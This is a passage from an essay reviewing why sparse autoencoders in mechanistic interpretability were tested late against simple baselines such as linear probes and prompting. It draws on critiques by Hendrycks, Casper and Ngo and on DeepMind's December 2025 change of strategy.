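Farrell and colleagues' negative result on unlearning came out the same month. Even someone who had long complained about missing baselines expected SAEs to do well once researchers included them. This counts against the idea that everyone avoided the test because they foresaw the outcome.

### Hendrycks's criticism

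Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, criticised mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Commenting on DeepMind's change of strategy in December 2025, he wrote that he had been sceptical for years and that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". He said his scepticism was why he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety.

He also linked to *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), a post whose position is less clear. Woodside and Hendrycks used transparency as one of four headings for research worth doing. They included criticisms of each area but warned that they did not necessarily agree with them.

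Hendrycks published his fullest argument two months after DeepMind's decision, so it can't count as a prediction. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can use only a short explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a much smaller model should have been able to do the same job. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

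This is a reasonable argument against hoping for a complete explanation that people can follow. It doesn't imply that SAEs will perform worse than linear probes, since a rough description might still contain a good detector for one concept. Hendrycks and Hiscott also conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent", which is hard to reconcile with the discoveries researchers have made using SAEs.

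The history of earlier interpretability methods is relevant to the delay. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model's decision, looked convincing until researchers replaced layers of the model with random values and found that some maps barely changed. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another. SAE researchers therefore had recent examples of appealing explanations that failed simple checks. Bricken and colleagues did run one such check in 2023 by shuffling a model's weights, but this kind of check doesn't show whether a method is useful.

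### Why better comparisons took a year

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, which partly explains why researchers relied on scores such as reconstruction error. But it doesn't explain why they didn't use practical tasks. Researchers can test a detector for harmful requests with labelled requests, without a list of the model's features. Makelov and colleagues gave the lack of such a list as a reason for testing SAEs on specific tasks, and Smith and colleagues later made the same argument.

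The proxy metrics are a better explanation, because they always gave researchers something to improve. Nanda said that in the first half of 2024 his team had "some pretty mediocre metrics", but they were numbers the team could try to do better on. He didn't think he had learned much in those months.

In its written account from December 2025, the DeepMind team said it had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed faster by measuring success on tasks. The team had hoped that SAEs could turn any activation into something readable, but in the first six months after "Towards Monosemanticity" it learned little about whether this was possible. Researchers had shown that the method still worked on large models, and new designs had reduced the reconstruction error. But the team could not say how low the error needed to be, or what a given reduction would make possible.

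The team had since adopted a strategy based on task tests, so the account also supports its new approach. It is still fairly credible, because the team admits mistakes in its own work. It simplifies the history a little, since the steering trials of April 2024 and Makelov and colleagues' paper, which Nanda co-wrote, both date from the period when the team says it learned little. Those tests gave mixed results on old, small models, and nobody had agreed how bad a result would have to be to change the team's plans.

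Many researchers also believed that understanding models had to come first. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, a co-founder who leads the company's interpretability research, wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important open problem. SAEs seemed to offer a way past it, so the natural next step was to see how far they could go. A month later, Anthropic described new tests for its dictionaries that measured how interpretable the features were.

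The possible payoff also mattered to Nanda. According to a summary of an interview recorded with Rob Wiblin in July 2025, his view of mechanistic interpretability had changed from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Someone betting on a small chance of a huge payoff can reasonably accept poor results on small tasks for a while, because most of the expected value lies in a later breakthrough. But it is then important to decide in advance what result would end the bet.

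The shortage of SAEs for capable models explains much of the delay for outside researchers. The unlearning comparison, AxBench, the probing study and DeepMind's test all used Gemma Scope and appeared within seven months of its release. Training similar SAEs privately would have been expensive. Even in March 2025, Smith and colleagues listed cheaper training as a worthwhile research goal because of the "major up front cost".

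Cost is a poor excuse for late checks at companies that had already trained large SAEs. Anthropic could have compared its Golden Gate Bridge latent with a simple instruction, and OpenAI already had the labelled datasets it needed to train linear probes. Casper acknowledged that the cost of training an SAE makes a fair comparison difficult, because edits take little compute once the SAE exists, but he thought this was no reason to leave out baselines.

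One reader defended Anthropic by arguing that outsiders could test whether SAEs were useful, but only a large company could find out whether the method worked on its largest models. This was a good reason to publish the scaling result first. It would have been more convincing if Anthropic had released the SAEs or the model so that outsiders could test whether the SAEs were useful.

Researchers could compare an SAE with one established method without a shared benchmark. Farrell and colleagues published their unlearning test about two months before the first release of SAEBench. A shared benchmark would have helped designers compare SAEs with each other, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues called the lack of good metrics "a major bottleneck" when they turned the test by Marks and colleagues into an automatic score.

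Subhash and Josh found that weak baselines made the early results look better than they were. This may be partly because mechanistic interpretability developed separately from an older community of language model researchers who were used to training probes. AxBench came mostly from Stanford and included many methods from outside SAE research. One of its co-authors, Atticus Geiger, criticized SAEs for a different reason. In a 2024 talk, *The Current State of Interpretability and Ideas for Scaling Up*, he argued that SAE research neglected the theory of causation, and that researchers should learn features from experiments in which they change a model's activations.

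### Did prestige hold back criticism?

Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that attention to mechanistic interpretability depended too much on Anthropic's leaders and on grantmakers. In his December comment, Hendrycks also complained of a "genius worship culture" around Olah. Casper suspected that Anthropic's research might partly be "safety washing", meaning work that mainly makes a company look responsible. He cited the publicity around each paper and Anthropic's decision not to submit its work for peer review. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the 2023 dialogue, thought people consistently overrated the team's papers. He would have preferred work on simple tools that were already useful.

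Mechanistic interpretability was growing quickly but was still "a small field", as Anthropic wrote in April 2024, so a few well-known papers could easily influence what others worked on. Smith and colleagues later thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs. But nobody seems to have measured how much funding or staff time went to SAEs, or how much of that was due to Anthropic's reputation rather than the results.

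Casper's example of the harm done by publicity is also disputed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding how AI models work. Casper thought the way Anthropic presented its research had helped create this impression. Nanda replied that the firm was lying, not misled, and another reader noted that Anthropic's own paper discussed its limits openly. Casper agreed that these points were largely fair but still thought broad claims about "interpretable features" contributed to the misunderstanding.

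There is little sign that prestige stopped anyone from reporting that SAEs had failed. If it had, most of the negative results should have come from outsiders, but longtime SAE researchers co-wrote two of the four main tests and ran a third. They published results that went against their own earlier work, and Kantamneni and Engels publicly reversed a favourable conclusion. However, prestige may well have drawn too many people into improving SAEs.

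### What an earlier test could have shown

Researchers could have tested concept detection in October 2023. SAEs for small models took little time to train, and public datasets for text classification already existed. Linear probes would probably have outperformed SAEs then too, because the larger dictionaries and newer designs that came in 2024 didn't help much in the later probing study.

Such a result would have been inconclusive at the time, because the poor reconstructions of the early SAEs could have explained it. But if DeepMind's team had repeated the test on each new design, it would have learned much earlier that lower reconstruction error did not lead to better detection.

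An even simpler experiment could have revealed feature absorption, since Chanin and colleagues' toy demonstration of it needed no language model. Conjecture had a suitable method in 2022, but its data contained no feature whose presence always implied another's.

The steering and unlearning tests could have been run only months earlier than they were. Comparing steering with prompting required SAEs on chat models, so Anthropic could realistically have done it in May 2024, eight months before AxBench. The biology questions and the fine-tuning method in the unlearning test both date from March 2024, seven months before Farrell and colleagues published. Nanda makes a similar point about newer problems, saying that researchers could not study how to stop a model from recognising tests until models had become good at recognising them.

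An early test with weak baselines could also have given the wrong answer. Subhash and Josh's first probing experiments wrongly favored SAEs for this reason, and a similar result in late 2023 might have increased the enthusiasm for SAEs.

### Should practical tasks decide so early?

Some researchers reject the idea that early work must prove useful on practical tasks. Responding to DeepMind's new strategy in December 2025, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. He worried that asking every project to justify its impact would discourage open-ended research.

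DeepMind's team had anticipated this kind of objection in its original post and thought it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research the field needed. They wanted some to continue but thought the field already had too much, because many researchers choose it for its intellectual appeal.

The examples of Newton and Darwin are a better argument for choosing a subject freely than for working without tests. Astronomers could check Newton's theory against the positions of the planets, whether or not the theory was useful. Lowering the reconstruction error was not a test of this kind, but DeepMind's proposal allows for such tests, since a "task" can be as simple as predicting what will happen if researchers change a model in a certain way.

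According to DeepMind's account, Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end of a project but less helpful during the research. His team starts with an odd behaviour and tries many tools until it understands what is happening. DeepMind's researchers consider the team unusually successful, but doubt that most others could work with so few constraints.

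A check can also use the wrong task. The main tests of 2024 and 2025 covered only known concepts, whereas Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown ones. If the field had run only such tests in 2023 and accepted the results as final, it might never have trained the large dictionaries that later helped researchers find the toxic persona in GPT-4o. After their own negative result, Kantamneni and Engels regarded practical applications as the main way to find out whether a method works, but added that many great scientific advances took years to become useful.
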